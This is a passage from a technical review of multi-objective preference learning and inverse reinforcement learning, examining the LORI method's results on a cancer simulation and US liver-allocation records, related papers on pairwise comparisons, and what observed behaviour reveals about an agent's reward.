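| T-REX | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 0.214 ± 0.007 |
| LORI | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 0.103 ± 0.089 |

Even a perfect method might not have done much better than LORI. When both treatments keep the average count at 5 or more, they tie exactly on the first reward, and the expert picks the one with the larger tumour at least 10% of the time. If the test answers contain the same noise, no method could correctly predict more than about 90% of those comparisons. Hüyük and colleagues don't report how accurately the true rewards would have predicted the test answers.

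They also trained a new treatment policy on each learned reward, and another to copy the doctors. They compared each pair of policies by how often the expert would prefer a patient's record under one policy to a record under the other. They couldn't compare total rewards as usual, because the expert has two rewards.

| Policy | Preferred to the doctors' policy | Best policy preferred to it |
|---|---|---|
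| Copying the doctors | 55.7% ± 1.3 | 70.0% ± 1.6 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 65.6% ± 1.1 | 82.5% ± 0.2 |
| T-REX | 65.7% ± 1.2 | 82.4% ± 0.5 |
| LORI | 71.5% ± 3.8 | 62.0% ± 16 |
| Best policy | 75.1% ± 1.3 | – |

In a direct comparison, the expert preferred LORI's policy to T-REX's 68.9% of the time, plus or minus 15 percentage points. Hüyük and colleagues don't say what their error bars measure. If 15 is a standard error, the result is compatible with no difference between the methods. If it is the standard deviation of the five runs, the standard error is about 7 and LORI is probably better. LORI's lead in predicting the expert's answers is uncertain for the same reason. Either way, LORI's results varied much more from run to run than those of the other methods. Policy training may have added to this variation, since Tercan and Prabhu found that standard methods struggle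 with targets like the count of 5.

### Where LORI's advantage came from

The simulation's setup gave LORI a strong advantage, because the expert's answers came from the same model that LORI fits, with two ordered rewards and a threshold on each. A real expert might combine her objectives in some other way, and the simulation doesn't measure how well LORI would do in that case.

LORI also differs from T-REX in two ways, its lexicographic order and its capped rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Hüyük and colleagues gave each of LORI's rewards a cap, which LORI could set wherever it fitted best, so it could learn that the white blood cell count stops mattering once it reaches 5. They gave T-REX a plain weighted sum of tumour volume and blood count, with no cap. Such a sum has to treat the difference between counts of 4 and 5 as equal in importance to the difference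 between 6 and 7, although to this expert the first is decisive and the second is irrelevant.

A single reward with a cap, such as 200 times the count (capped at 5) minus the tumour volume, would come much closer to this expert's priorities. Raising the count from 4.8 to 5 would then be worth 40 units of tumour volume, which is more than most patients start with. If T-REX had been able to learn such a reward, it might have closed much of the gap with LORI. Without testing this, we can't tell how much of LORI's lead came from ordering the rewards and how much from the cap.

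In a second experiment, the simulated expert had just one reward, 0.8 times the blood count minus 0.2 times the tumour volume. T-REX predicted 97.0% of her answers and LORI, still fitting two rewards, predicted 96.9%. This is reassuring for anyone who wants good predictions but doesn't know whether the expert has strict priorities. But because LORI fits an expert without strict priorities just as well, a good fit is no evidence of them. To provide that evidence, a researcher would have to show that two ordered rewards predict new answers clearly better than a single, equally flexible reward.

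The policy results from this experiment are harder to explain. The expert preferred LORI's policy to the doctors' 79.0% of the time, but preferred the supposedly best policy to the doctors' only 74.4% of the time. Hüyük and colleagues say that LORI should do well here because its model includes the single-reward model as a special case, but that can't explain why its policy did better than the supposedly best one. Training may not have found the best policy. A policy can also win more than half of all comparisons without having a higher average reward, if it usually wins narrowly and sometimes loses badly.

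In another experiment, the expert's priorities depended on the patient's age and switched at 40. Hüyük and colleagues gave LORI the general form of this rule and used it to estimate the age and abruptness of the switch. They write that the expert puts the tumour first for younger patients, but their formula puts it first for older ones.

### What a single score recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes what a researcher gets when she fits a single reward to the choices of an expert who doesn't have one. Its starting point is that comparison data encode only how often each option beats each other option in a given context. Everything else, including the idea that the options have scores, is an assumption the researcher adds.

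A single score fits the data exactly if we can give each option a positive number *h* so that the odds of *x* beating *y* are *h*(*x*)/*h*(*y*). For any three options A, B and C, if we multiply the odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, the numbers cancel and the result must be 1. For the three options in the cycle above, with the undecided cases split, the product is 1.13 × 1.13 × 1.27, or about 1.62, so no single score fits them exactly.

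Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a single score then gives the closest match to the true probabilities that any single score can, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The ranking the researcher learns therefore depends on which pairs she asks about. If she asks about all three pairs equally often, the best single score ranks C first, then B, then A. If she asks only about A against B and B against C, a single score fits both pairs perfectly and ranks A first, then B, then C. That score predicts that the expert will pick A over C 56% of the time, but the expert actually picks C 56% of the time.

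A perfect fit doesn't show that the expert has a single objective either. Pukdee and colleagues show that a single score always fits if the winning and losing options are drawn independently of each other in each context. Researchers can arrange this, for example by having one program write good answers to a question and another write bad ones. An answer's score then measures how much more often it appears among the winners than among the losers.

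### Letting the expert decline to choose

Researchers can get more information by allowing more answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the expert say that she prefers the first option, prefers the second, is indifferent, or finds the two incomparable. Two options are incomparable to her when each is better in some respect and she can't say which advantage matters more. According to Drago and colleagues, researchers usually treat such cases as errors and discard them.

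Their model gives each of the four answers a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. Suppose the first option is better by *δ₁* on one objective and by *δ₂* on another. The scores are then

- (*δ₁* + *δ₂*)/2 for preferring the first option
- −(*δ₁* + *δ₂*)/2 for preferring the second
- a constant *α* for indifference
- *γ* × |*δ₁* − *δ₂*|/√2 + *β* for incomparability, where *γ* measures how sensitive the expert is to conflict and *β* is another constant.

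Here *α* has a different meaning from the one in LORI. If *α* is 1, *β* is 0 and *γ* is 0.5, the probabilities for three pairs of treatments are:

| Advantage of the first treatment (blood count, tumour) | Prefers first | Prefers second | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +4 | 94% | under 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| +4, −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |

The two models make different predictions for the last row. If blood count comes first and 4 is well above the threshold, an expert who follows LORI's model almost always prefers the first treatment, however poorly it controls the tumour. An expert who follows Drago and colleagues' model becomes more likely to call the two treatments incomparable as the conflict between the objectives grows.

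Adding the fourth answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can both behave sensibly in extreme cases and guarantee that the function minimized during learning is convex. Roughly, this is because "incomparable" should be the most likely answer when the advantages are (4, −4) or (−4, 4), but not halfway between them at (0, 0), where the treatments are equal. Its probability would have to fall and then rise again between those two points, which convexity doesn't allow.

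A computer may therefore settle on a solution that isn't the best. Drago and colleagues give a limit on how far wrong it can be, but the part of this limit that depends on how often the expert answers "incomparable" doesn't shrink with more data. They also give a method that finds the best solution in a reasonable time when there are two objectives, and leave the case of three as an open problem.

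LORI doesn't allow the fourth answer, but its fitting problem isn't convex either. Suppose the expert chose *x* over *y*, and take the noise and thresholds from the cancer simulation. Her choice has a probability of 90% if LORI's rewards make *x* equal to *y* on the first reward and 0.5 better on the second, and also if they make *x* 0.2 better on the first and 1.5 worse on the second. Halfway between these two explanations, where *x* is 0.1 better on the first reward and 0.5 worse on the second, the probability is only 50%. A search that starts near one explanation may never reach the other, even if the other fits the remaining answers better. This could be one reason LORI's results varied so much between runs.

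### Which objectives the four answers identify

Drago and colleagues also ask what an unlimited supply of four-way answers would reveal, assuming that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the researcher compares a wide enough range of options. The sum of the objectives is always identifiable. How much else we can learn depends on how many objectives there are:

- With two, we can recover both objectives, except that we can't tell which is which, and we don't learn how large the conflicts between them are. An expert who is very sensitive to small conflicts gives the same answers as one who is less sensitive to large conflicts.
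- With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

The second result follows from how the model measures conflict. Its probabilities depend only on the sum of the advantages and their spread. Suppose one treatment is better than another by 3 on the first objective and equal on the other two. The sum is 3 and the average is 1, so the advantages differ from the average by 2, −1 and −1. If it were instead worse by 1 on the first objective and better by 2 on each of the others, the sum would still be 3 and the differences would be −2, 1 and 1, which are equally spread out. The expert would give each answer with the same probability in both cases, although the objectives conflict only in the second.

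The model can't recover a priority order, because all its objectives count equally in the sum. An expert who ranks blood count strictly first would almost never answer "incomparable", because a lexicographic ordering is complete. Under this model, her answers would therefore look much like those of someone with a single objective.

The number of objectives has to be known in advance. The paper is mainly theoretical, and its only illustration is a small grid world. We don't yet know how well its model describes real people.

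### How a forced choice hides unresolved conflict

Four hypothetical doctors are comparing two treatments. Treatment P is much better for the patient's blood count, and treatment Q is much better for the tumour.

1. The first doctor ranks blood count strictly first.
2. The second can't decide which advantage matters more. If she has to answer, she picks the treatment that is less likely to do immediate harm, which is P.
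3. The third can't decide either, and picks at random if she has to answer.
4. The fourth thinks the two advantages are exactly equal, and also picks at random.

| Doctor | Answer if forced to choose | Answer if free to decline | Forced choice after Q improves slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | P | P | P |
| Undecided, picks the safer one | P | incomparable | P |
| Undecided, picks at random | P half the time | incomparable | P half the time |
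| Indifferent | P half the time | indifferent | Q |

If all four doctors have to choose, the second makes the same choices as the first, so LORI, or any other method that assumes strict priorities, would conclude that she puts blood count strictly first. A policy trained on her answers would always protect the blood count, even in cases she might have preferred to leave to the patient.

The third doctor's random choices look like indifference. A single reward would give the two treatments the same score, and LORI could attribute her answers to noise or large thresholds. A researcher can tell her apart from the fourth doctor by making Q slightly better, since a small improvement will lead someone who is indifferent to choose Q, but not someone who can't decide. This test doesn't help with the first two doctors, who pick P both times. To tell them apart, the researcher has to let them decline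 to choose or ask them why they chose P.

Some psychological evidence suggests this matters in practice. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which Tversky and Eldar Shafir found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. In a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could put off choosing were more consistent than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard model.

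An expert may also say "incomparable" because the question is unclear or she doesn't want to think about it. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that unclear questions and missing information can produce this answer, but their model covers only real conflicts between objectives.

### One teacher for each objective

Researchers can also avoid the conflict by asking about each objective separately. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with several teachers who each care about a different objective. In one simulation, an agent learns to control a running robot from two teachers, one who prefers it to run fast and one who prefers it to save energy. LEMUR learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. It then trains a set of policies that give the teachers different weights, and the user picks one.

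Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, controlling two running or hopping robots, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. The teachers were programs that judged by known rewards, so the researchers could check the results. Of the six methods compared, LEMUR came closest to the performance of an agent trained directly on those rewards. Two of the other methods, which pooled all the teachers' answers or averaged their rewards, made almost no progress.

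The scoring favored methods that learn a set of policies, because each teacher's score came from whichever policy suited that teacher best, while a method with only one policy had to satisfy both teachers with it. The fairest comparison is with PbMORL, which also trained six policies but learned from pooled answers. LEMUR's policies covered clearly more of the range of possible trade-offs than PbMORL's on the hopping robot, and the two methods' coverage was within one standard deviation on the other three tasks.

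The only human teachers were the researchers. Two of them answered 200 questions each, one preferring speed and the other calm movement, and the robot learned visibly different ways of running. Adikari and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept.

In the main experiments, each question also specified exactly how much weight the teacher should give each component of the task. A program can easily follow this instruction. Drago and colleagues object to a similar method because people would have to put numbers on their objectives before they could answer, and because the weights supply the information that comparisons can't reveal. LEMUR also worked in a version without these weights.

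LEMUR doesn't learn which teacher should come first. The training procedure and the user's final choice set the weights between teachers, and the answers don't affect them. If the doctors in the cancer example first judged which treatment was gentler on the blood and which did more against the tumour, a researcher could learn the two objectives without making anyone resolve a conflict between them. To find out whether one objective takes priority, she would still have to ask about treatments where the two conflict, and let the doctors say they can't decide.

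## Liver transplants in the United States: priorities read from allocation records

Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to records of real decisions about who received a donated liver in the United States. In the cancer simulation, they had programmed the expert's objectives and could check LORI's results against them. Nobody knows the true rewards behind the liver decisions, but the rules that determine which patient gets the first offer are public, so we can compare them with the priorities LORI inferred.

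### The rules in 2019

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets national rules for allocating organs. According to a policy notice from OPTN (2017), a computer removes patients who can't receive the liver because of their size or blood type and ranks the others. The local organ procurement organization then offers the liver to the ranked patients in order.

For most adults, the ranking depends heavily on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score of up to 40 that measures how sick a patient is. According to a proposal by OPTN (2017), a patient with a score of 20 has about an 11% risk of dying within three months without a transplant, and a patient with a score of 40 has a risk of nearly 100%. The ranking also depended on geography. The country had 11 regions, which contained 58 smaller donation areas.

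The OPTN (2019) rules for livers from adult donors list 52 categories in strict order. The most urgent patients in the donor's region, who have a special status (1A or 1B) instead of a MELD score, come first. Patients with a score of 40 in the donor's own area come next, then those with 40 elsewhere in the region, then those with 39 in the area, and so on down to 35. After that, everyone in the area with a score from 15 to 34 comes before anyone else in the region with a score in that range.

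Suppose a donor has blood type O. The rules rank these six patients as follows:

| Rank | MELD score | Blood type | Where the patient is registered | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 36 | O | elsewhere in the region | 12 |
| 2nd | 35 | O | donor's area | 13 |
| 3rd | 16 | O | donor's area | 15 |
| 4th | 34 | O | elsewhere in the region | 16 |
| 5th | 40 | O | another region | 19 |
| 6th | 40 | A | donor's area | 23 |

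The order is lexicographic in form, because the computer finishes each category before starting the next, but it doesn't put need strictly first. Within a region, patients with MELD scores of 35 and above are ranked by MELD and then by location, while those with scores from 15 to 34 are ranked by location and then by MELD. The two sickest patients in the table come last, one because of distance and the other because of blood type.

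The tie-breakers are lexicographic too. Within a category, the computer usually compares MELD scores first, then how well the blood types match, then time spent at the current score or higher, and finally total waiting time.

Patients with status 1A or 1B are an exception, because the computer ranks them by their total points. The patient who has waited longest gets 10 points and the others get a fraction of 10. An identical blood type earns 10 points and a compatible one usually earns 5. A patient with a compatible type and the longest wait therefore has 15 points, and a patient with an identical type ranks above her if his wait earns him more than 5. MELD also involves trade-offs, since it combines the results of several blood tests into one number.

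A patient's score doesn't always come from blood tests. Adults with liver cancer who met certain conditions could eventually get a score three points below the median for transplant recipients, even if their livers still worked fairly well.

Being first on the list doesn't guarantee a transplant, because the patient or the transplant team can decline the offer. The allocation rules set out what happens to a liver after some kinds of refusal. They don't rank patients by how much longer a transplant would let them live.

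### How LORI estimated need and benefit

Hüyük and colleagues used patients who were on the waiting list in 2019 and whose records contained all the information needed for the analysis. This left 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over every other patient who could have received that liver, which gave 2,450,718 comparisons.

That is about 622 comparisons per liver, but each liver's comparisons all come from a single allocation, so the data contain far fewer independent decisions than comparisons. The sample is also incomplete. The *OPTN/SRTR 2019 Annual Data Report* counts 8,896 liver transplants that year, 8,372 of them from deceased donors.

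The patients may also be unrepresentative. If each of the 3,942 livers went to a different patient in the sample, 97% of these patients received one. The comparisons would then mostly show who got a liver sooner, and reveal little about people who died waiting.

Hüyük and colleagues estimated need and benefit by fitting two Cox models, a standard method for relating patients' characteristics to their risk of death over time. The first uses age, sex and four blood measurements to estimate how many days a patient would live without a transplant. The second estimates how many days the patient would live after receiving a particular liver. It uses details of the donor and more information about the patient, such as diabetes and earlier surgery. The researchers based this method on one that the UK uses to allocate livers.

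Benefit is the second estimate minus the first. Need, as defined in the appendix, is minus the number of days a patient would survive without a transplant. The main text leaves out the minus sign, which would give healthier patients a higher need. A patient who would live 35 days has a need of −35, and one who would live 100 days has a need of −100, so the first is needier by 65 days. The positive weights on need therefore favor sicker patients.

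Need is part of benefit under these definitions. If two patients would both live 3,000 days after a transplant, the one who would die 65 days sooner without it scores 65 days higher on both need and benefit. The two objectives conflict only when the less needy patient would live longer after a transplant than the other patient, by more than the difference in need.

The estimate of need uses creatinine, bilirubin, sodium and a measure of blood clotting, which are also the main inputs to the MELD score. The estimate should therefore predict who gets an offer, at least among patients without special scores.

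### The fitted models in days

T-REX, which learns a single reward, gave

*r* = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need.

One day of need is therefore worth 0.0137/0.0086, or about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. LORI's two rewards were

*r₁* = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944

*r₂* = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830.

The first reward depends almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit. Dividing each threshold by the main weight in its reward gives about 64 days of need and 34 days of benefit. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, "guaranteeing" that the needier patient receives the liver. In the caption to a graph of the trade-off, they write more cautiously that it is "almost impossible" for benefit to compensate.

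Each row of the table tests this claim with two patients, one who is needier and one who would benefit more. The second and third columns show how much more the second patient must benefit for the two to have equal chances of being chosen. The last column shows LORI's probability that the needier patient is chosen if the other patient's benefit is unlimited but counts only in the second reward.

| Difference in need | Benefit for equal chances, T-REX | Benefit for equal chances, LORI | Needier patient's chance against unlimited benefit, LORI |
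|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48 days | 30 days | 38% |
| 60 days | 96 days | 75 days | 48% |
| 65 days | 104 days | 130 days | 50% |
| 70 days | 112 days | 790 days | 52% |
| 130 days | 207 days | 9,100 days | 71% |
| 222 days | 354 days | 21,900 days | 90% |

LORI's model has a sharp bend at a difference of about 65 days, but it doesn't guarantee that the needier patient is chosen there, because a difference equal to LORI's threshold counts only half the time. She has an even chance at 65 days and about a 71% chance at 130 days, and she still loses one time in ten at 222 days.

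Benefit can also outweigh need beyond the threshold, because it has a small weight in the first reward. Past about 64 days, offsetting each extra day of need takes roughly 139 more days of benefit. Offsetting a 130-day difference in need would take about 25 years of benefit, so this hardly matters in practice. But a 70-day difference takes only about 790 days, or a little over two years. Because the published weights are rounded, the true figure for 70 days could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,600 days.

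LORI's second threshold rose from a starting value of 1 to 1.8830, although the published formula should push it towards zero. The program presumably handled ties on both rewards differently from the formula. The third column is based on splitting such ties evenly between the two patients. They don't affect the last column, because the second reward never ties when benefit is unlimited.

We also don't know which model predicts allocations better, because Hüyük and colleagues report accuracy on new comparisons for the cancer simulation but not for the liver data. They also give no error bars for the liver weights. LORI can also fit an expert with a single reward, so finding two ordered rewards here is weak evidence that one really takes priority over the other.

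New data could settle this, because the two models make very different predictions. If two patients are equally needy but one would gain 1,000 more days from the liver, T-REX predicts almost no chance that the patient who would gain less receives it, while LORI predicts a chance of about 27%.

### Distance, blood type and changing rules

Both models use only need and benefit. Blood type slightly affects the estimate of benefit, but Hüyük and colleagues describe no adjustment for its role in the ranking, and neither model includes distance. When a local patient with a score of 16 gets a liver ahead of a patient with 34 elsewhere in the region, the official reason is location. In a model without location, the result can be explained only by benefit or chance.

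Location was related to need. In 2016, the median MELD score at transplant ranged from 20 in some donation areas to 40 in others, so leaving location out could bias the fitted weights in either direction. If location had nothing to do with need or benefit, leaving it out would mostly add noise and make the weights too small. The priority for need would then look weaker than it is among patients in the same area, and the needier patient's 71% chance at 130 days might reflect geography more than any willingness to trade need for benefit.

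The 65-day threshold doesn't correspond to anything in the rules. A single point of MELD decides the order of patients within a category, but even a large difference may not matter between categories.

The rules also changed in May 2019, when OPTN replaced donation areas and regions with circles around the donor's hospital. OPTN then went back to the old boundaries to comply with a court order of May 17, according to a notice from Transplant Living, a website for patients. A new national board for reviewing special scores, introduced at the same time as the circles, stayed in place. LORI fitted one set of rewards to patients whose places on the list depended on different rules at different times.

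### Whose priorities are they?

Hüyük and colleagues argue that their result makes sense because livers are offered in order of need, and clinicians then accept or reject the offers based on benefit. But making offers in order of need doesn't mean that need has priority in the outcome. Suppose three patients are on the list for a liver, and each patient's clinician accepts it only if it would add at least 500 days of life.

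| Patient | Days without a transplant | Days this liver would add | Clinician's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 40 | 200 | declines |
| Second | 150 | 600 | accepts |
| Third | 300 | 900 | receives no offer |

The liver goes to the neediest patient who would benefit enough from it, just as the courier firm took the fastest route with a safety score of at least 8. The first patient would not get this liver however needy she was, because she would benefit too little from it. In that sense benefit comes before need, which is the opposite of LORI's order.

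Real clinicians probably don't use a fixed cutoff. They may accept a worse liver for a patient who has little time left, which would give need more influence. In any case, a clinician who declines a liver is comparing it with one the same patient might get later, not comparing her patient with the next one on the list. LORI's second reward therefore describes a pattern in the results, and perhaps nobody ranks patients by benefit when their needs are similar.

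Organ procurement organizations also sometimes depart from the official order. When they do, a lower-ranked patient receives a liver that the skipped patients did not refuse, so the record of who received it does not reflect the ranking.

A better analysis would use the computer's ranked lists to learn how the rule uses need, distance and blood type, and would study clinicians' responses to offers separately to learn what they accept. Comparing only patients in the same category with the same blood type would also remove much of the effect of geography.

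LORI was right on one point, that need matters more than expected benefit. The written rules give need a large role and don't use expected benefit to rank patients. But T-REX also gave need more weight per day, so this agreement isn't evidence for two ordered rewards over one.

### From categories to a composite score

In January 2020, a court allowed OPTN to bring back the circles. According to Transplant Living, they have radii of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles, and the most urgent patients within the largest circle come first. OPTN's notice (2020) still lists ordered categories, each with a minimum MELD score and a maximum distance.

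In December 2021, OPTN's liver committee began work on a different system, "continuous distribution", which would give each patient a composite score that adds up points for several attributes, such as medical urgency and blood type. OPTN (2023) objects that categories draw "hard boundaries" between patients, such as those just inside and just outside a circle. It expects the new system to be fairer and more transparent, and OPTN (2024) also expects it to be more efficient.

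Suppose two patients are at hospitals 149 and 151 nautical miles from the donor. If priority depends on distance circles with a boundary at 150 nautical miles, the closer patient can rank ahead even if the other is somewhat sicker. A composite score would lower the farther patient's total by only a few points at most for the extra two miles, and being sicker could offset that. If the attributes had finitely many levels, the committee could still give one attribute strict priority in a composite score by weighting it heavily enough.

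OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* describes an exercise in which the committee asked the public to help choose the weights. It used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare attributes two at a time and judge how much more important one is than the other. The usual scale stops at nine times as important, so someone who thought urgency should always come before distance could not express this in a single comparison on that scale.

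The committee was still working out the details in May 2025. Members found it hard to understand how the attributes they had chosen would affect patients' access to livers, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). They were also discussing how special scores should work, and agreed to limit them to medical urgency in the first version.

Two months later, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, told it to pause all new policy work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) explains that OPTN first had to deal with organs that went to patients out of sequence, a problem that affects every type of organ. HRSA wanted to review the known problems with existing rules before OPTN wrote new ones.

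On July 18, the liver committee heard that the pause in work on continuous distribution was "not a cancellation" (minutes, OPTN 2025). Members worried about losing momentum and turned to smaller changes within the current system, including how it ranks patients with liver cancer. In an August memo, HRSA (2025) said it expected the work to resume as resources allowed.

The pause was still in place in January 2026. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that a working group had drafted three proposals on allocation out of sequence, including an official definition of an "offer", and that HRSA and OPTN's board were reviewing them. Lungs already have continuous distribution, and HRSA announced that changes to that policy had taken effect in spring 2026. MELD is still used for livers. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) gives each donor hospital a new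 median, which is used to set many patients' special scores.

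## An agent observed while it acts: what its behaviour leaves undetermined

The liver records showed which patients could have received each organ, as well as who did. An observer who only watches an agent act has less information, because nobody has asked the agent to compare its actions with alternatives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether a controller's best actions reveal the costs it minimizes.

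An observer can ignore this question if she only wants to copy the agent, but she needs the reward to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. The tax's effect depends on what investors want from trading, which their present trades may not show.

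### One policy, four explanations

Suppose a hospital robot rides an automatic shuttle between its dock and a ward. Every minute it presses one of two buttons. Green takes it to the dock or keeps it there, and red takes it to the ward or keeps it there. A minute in the ward yields one unit of work and carries a 0.001 probability of injuring a patient. A minute at the dock yields no work and carries no risk of injury. The robot always presses green.

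For each of four explanations, the table shows where the robot would spend its time in the observed building and in three altered ones.

| What the robot pursues | As observed | Buttons swapped | Ward made safe | Risk cut to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety strictly first, then work | dock | dock | ward | dock |
| Work, minus 5,000 units per injury | dock | dock | ward | ward |
| Being near its charger | dock | dock | dock | dock |
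| Pressing green | dock | ward | dock | dock |

All four robots behave identically in the observed building. The second robot would lose 5 units on average for every unit of work it did in the ward, and any penalty above 1,000 would keep it at the dock.

An explanation like the fourth is always available, even if it looks silly, because Skalse and Abate's reward of 0 for a policy's own actions and −1 for all others makes any fixed deterministic policy optimal. Observing one such policy in one environment can therefore never show that an agent has strict priorities.

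Even if she knew that the robot puts safety first, she couldn't work out its second priority. Safety alone determines every choice in this building, so a robot that puts safety first and avoiding work second would also press green.

An agent with strict priorities may have several equally good policies, and a single reward can explain the whole set, at least when the agent discounts every objective. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the complete set of best policies for a single reward if each state has a list of acceptable actions and the set consists of every policy that keeps to those lists. Strict priorities produce such a set because, as Shakerinava and colleagues show, the best policies can be found by discarding actions state by state.

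No single reward fits an agent that wants to keep pressing the same button but doesn't care which, because a reward that makes "always green" and "always red" equally good makes every mixture of the two just as good. A single reward also can't make a coin toss the only best policy. The earlier robot with a fixed limit on its average risk did best by tossing a coin between the corridor and the tunnel. Unlike strict priorities, such a limit could therefore leave a hint in the robot's behaviour, although a robot that was indifferent between the routes might also toss a coin.

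### What mistakes add

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes gives the observer more information, because it should make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Researchers mostly use two models of such behaviour. In the Boltzmann-rational model, an action becomes exponentially more likely as the total reward the agent could earn afterwards increases. In the maximum causal entropy model, the agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably and takes into account that it will also act unpredictably later.

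Cao and colleagues use the second model. Let *π*(*a* | *s*) be the probability of action *a* in state *s*, *λ* the size of the bonus, and *γ* the discount factor. If the agent takes every action at least occasionally, the observer can choose any number *v*(*s*) she likes for each state, and the reward

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* × log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × (the average of *v* over the states that may follow)

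will explain the behaviour exactly. The number *v*(*s*) is then the total the agent expects from state *s* onwards, including the bonus.

Suppose the robot presses green 90% of the time in both places, with *λ* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5. Setting *v* to zero everywhere gives the first row of the table below, and setting it to 4.4 at the dock and zero in the ward gives the second.

| What matters | Dock, green | Dock, red | Ward, green | Ward, red |
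|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buttons | −0.1 | −2.3 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| The places | 2.1 | 2.1 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

In the first row, green is worth 2.2 more than red. In the second, the dock is worth 4.4 more than the ward, but the robot arrives a minute after pressing the button, so discounting halves the difference to 2.2. Both rewards lead to the same 90%.

The reward here consists of four numbers, one for each button in each place, but an observer of the behaviour learns only two, the probability of green in each place. In general, with *n* states and *k* actions, *n* of the *n* × *k* numbers remain free. In a building with 100 rooms and four actions, 100 of the 400 numbers would remain free, however long the observer watched.

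Cao and colleagues' formula works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, however the policy was produced. In any one environment, a single reward function can therefore exactly explain the behaviour of a robot that puts safety strictly first but sometimes presses the wrong button, just as one can for a robot that never errs.

Mistakes do help if the agent really has a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under either model, all the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour rank every policy in the same order. They can differ in only two ways:

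- Potential shaping assigns a number to each state. At every step, it adds the discounted number of the next state and subtracts the number of the current one. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the number for the starting state.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

An observer learns much less from perfect behaviour. If the robot never presses red, the observer can't tell whether pressing it at the dock would be worse than pressing it in the ward. According to Skalse and Abate, perfect behaviour determines the ranking of policies only in a few special cases.

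A single reward can rarely reproduce a lexicographic ranking of policies, so the ranking recovered for an agent with strict priorities must usually misorder some policies. The robot with two buttons is an exception, because more work always means more risk.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

People don't make mistakes in the way either model assumes. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model can misjudge how error-prone the agent is overall and still recover the right ranking of policies. If the agent departs from the model in any other way, the ranking can be wrong.

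Recovering the best policy is easier, because the agent only has to take every action occasionally and the best ones most often. The theorem is about single rewards, but the same reasoning applies to a robot with strict priorities. If the robot's most frequent action in each state is the lexicographically best one, the fitted reward will also make that action best. An observer could then copy the robot successfully in the same building while being wrong about its priorities.

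An observer might try to learn the robot's reward and its pattern of mistakes together. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this always allows degenerate solutions when the learner looks for the simplest joint explanation. A worrying example would be the conclusion that the robot is perfectly rational and just wants to press green.

### Several environments and several agents

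An observer can distinguish the two explanations in the last table by also watching a robot with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward depends on places, this robot gives more weight to where it will be in a minute and presses green 98% of the time. If the reward depends on buttons, it still presses green 90% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or act in different environments, their behaviour can determine the reward up to an added constant. The two situations must differ enough that, apart from trivial cases, no two sets of values, one for each agent, could produce the same pattern of incentives. Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into a computable test. The test combines the transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix, which must have 2*n* − 1 linearly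 independent columns if there are *n* states.

If only the discount factor differs, the test depends on how much the agent's actions affect where it goes next. The robot's two buttons pass this test. If both buttons led to the same place, a robot that cared about places would have no reason to prefer either, and observing it with a second discount factor would reveal nothing about that preference. Rolland and colleagues also point out that one agent is enough under the same condition, provided the observer already knows that the agent's reward depends only on the state. If she knows that only the place matters to the robot, she can infer from its 90% that the dock is worth 4.4 more.

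It's also possible that no single reward fits both agents. Suppose the more patient robot presses green 98% of the time at the dock but still 90% of the time in the ward. Under the maximum causal entropy model, changing the discount factor must multiply the odds of green by the same amount in both places, because each button leads to the same place wherever the robot starts. The observer could then rule out that the robots share a single reward and make mistakes the way the model assumes, but she couldn't conclude that they have strict priorities, since they may have different rewards or make mistakes in another way.

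In some environments, observing any number of agents is not enough to fully determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A robot might get an extra 10 units of reward on every sunny day. Because it can't change the weather, the bonus never affects its behaviour. Failing to detect the bonus is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond the robot's control.

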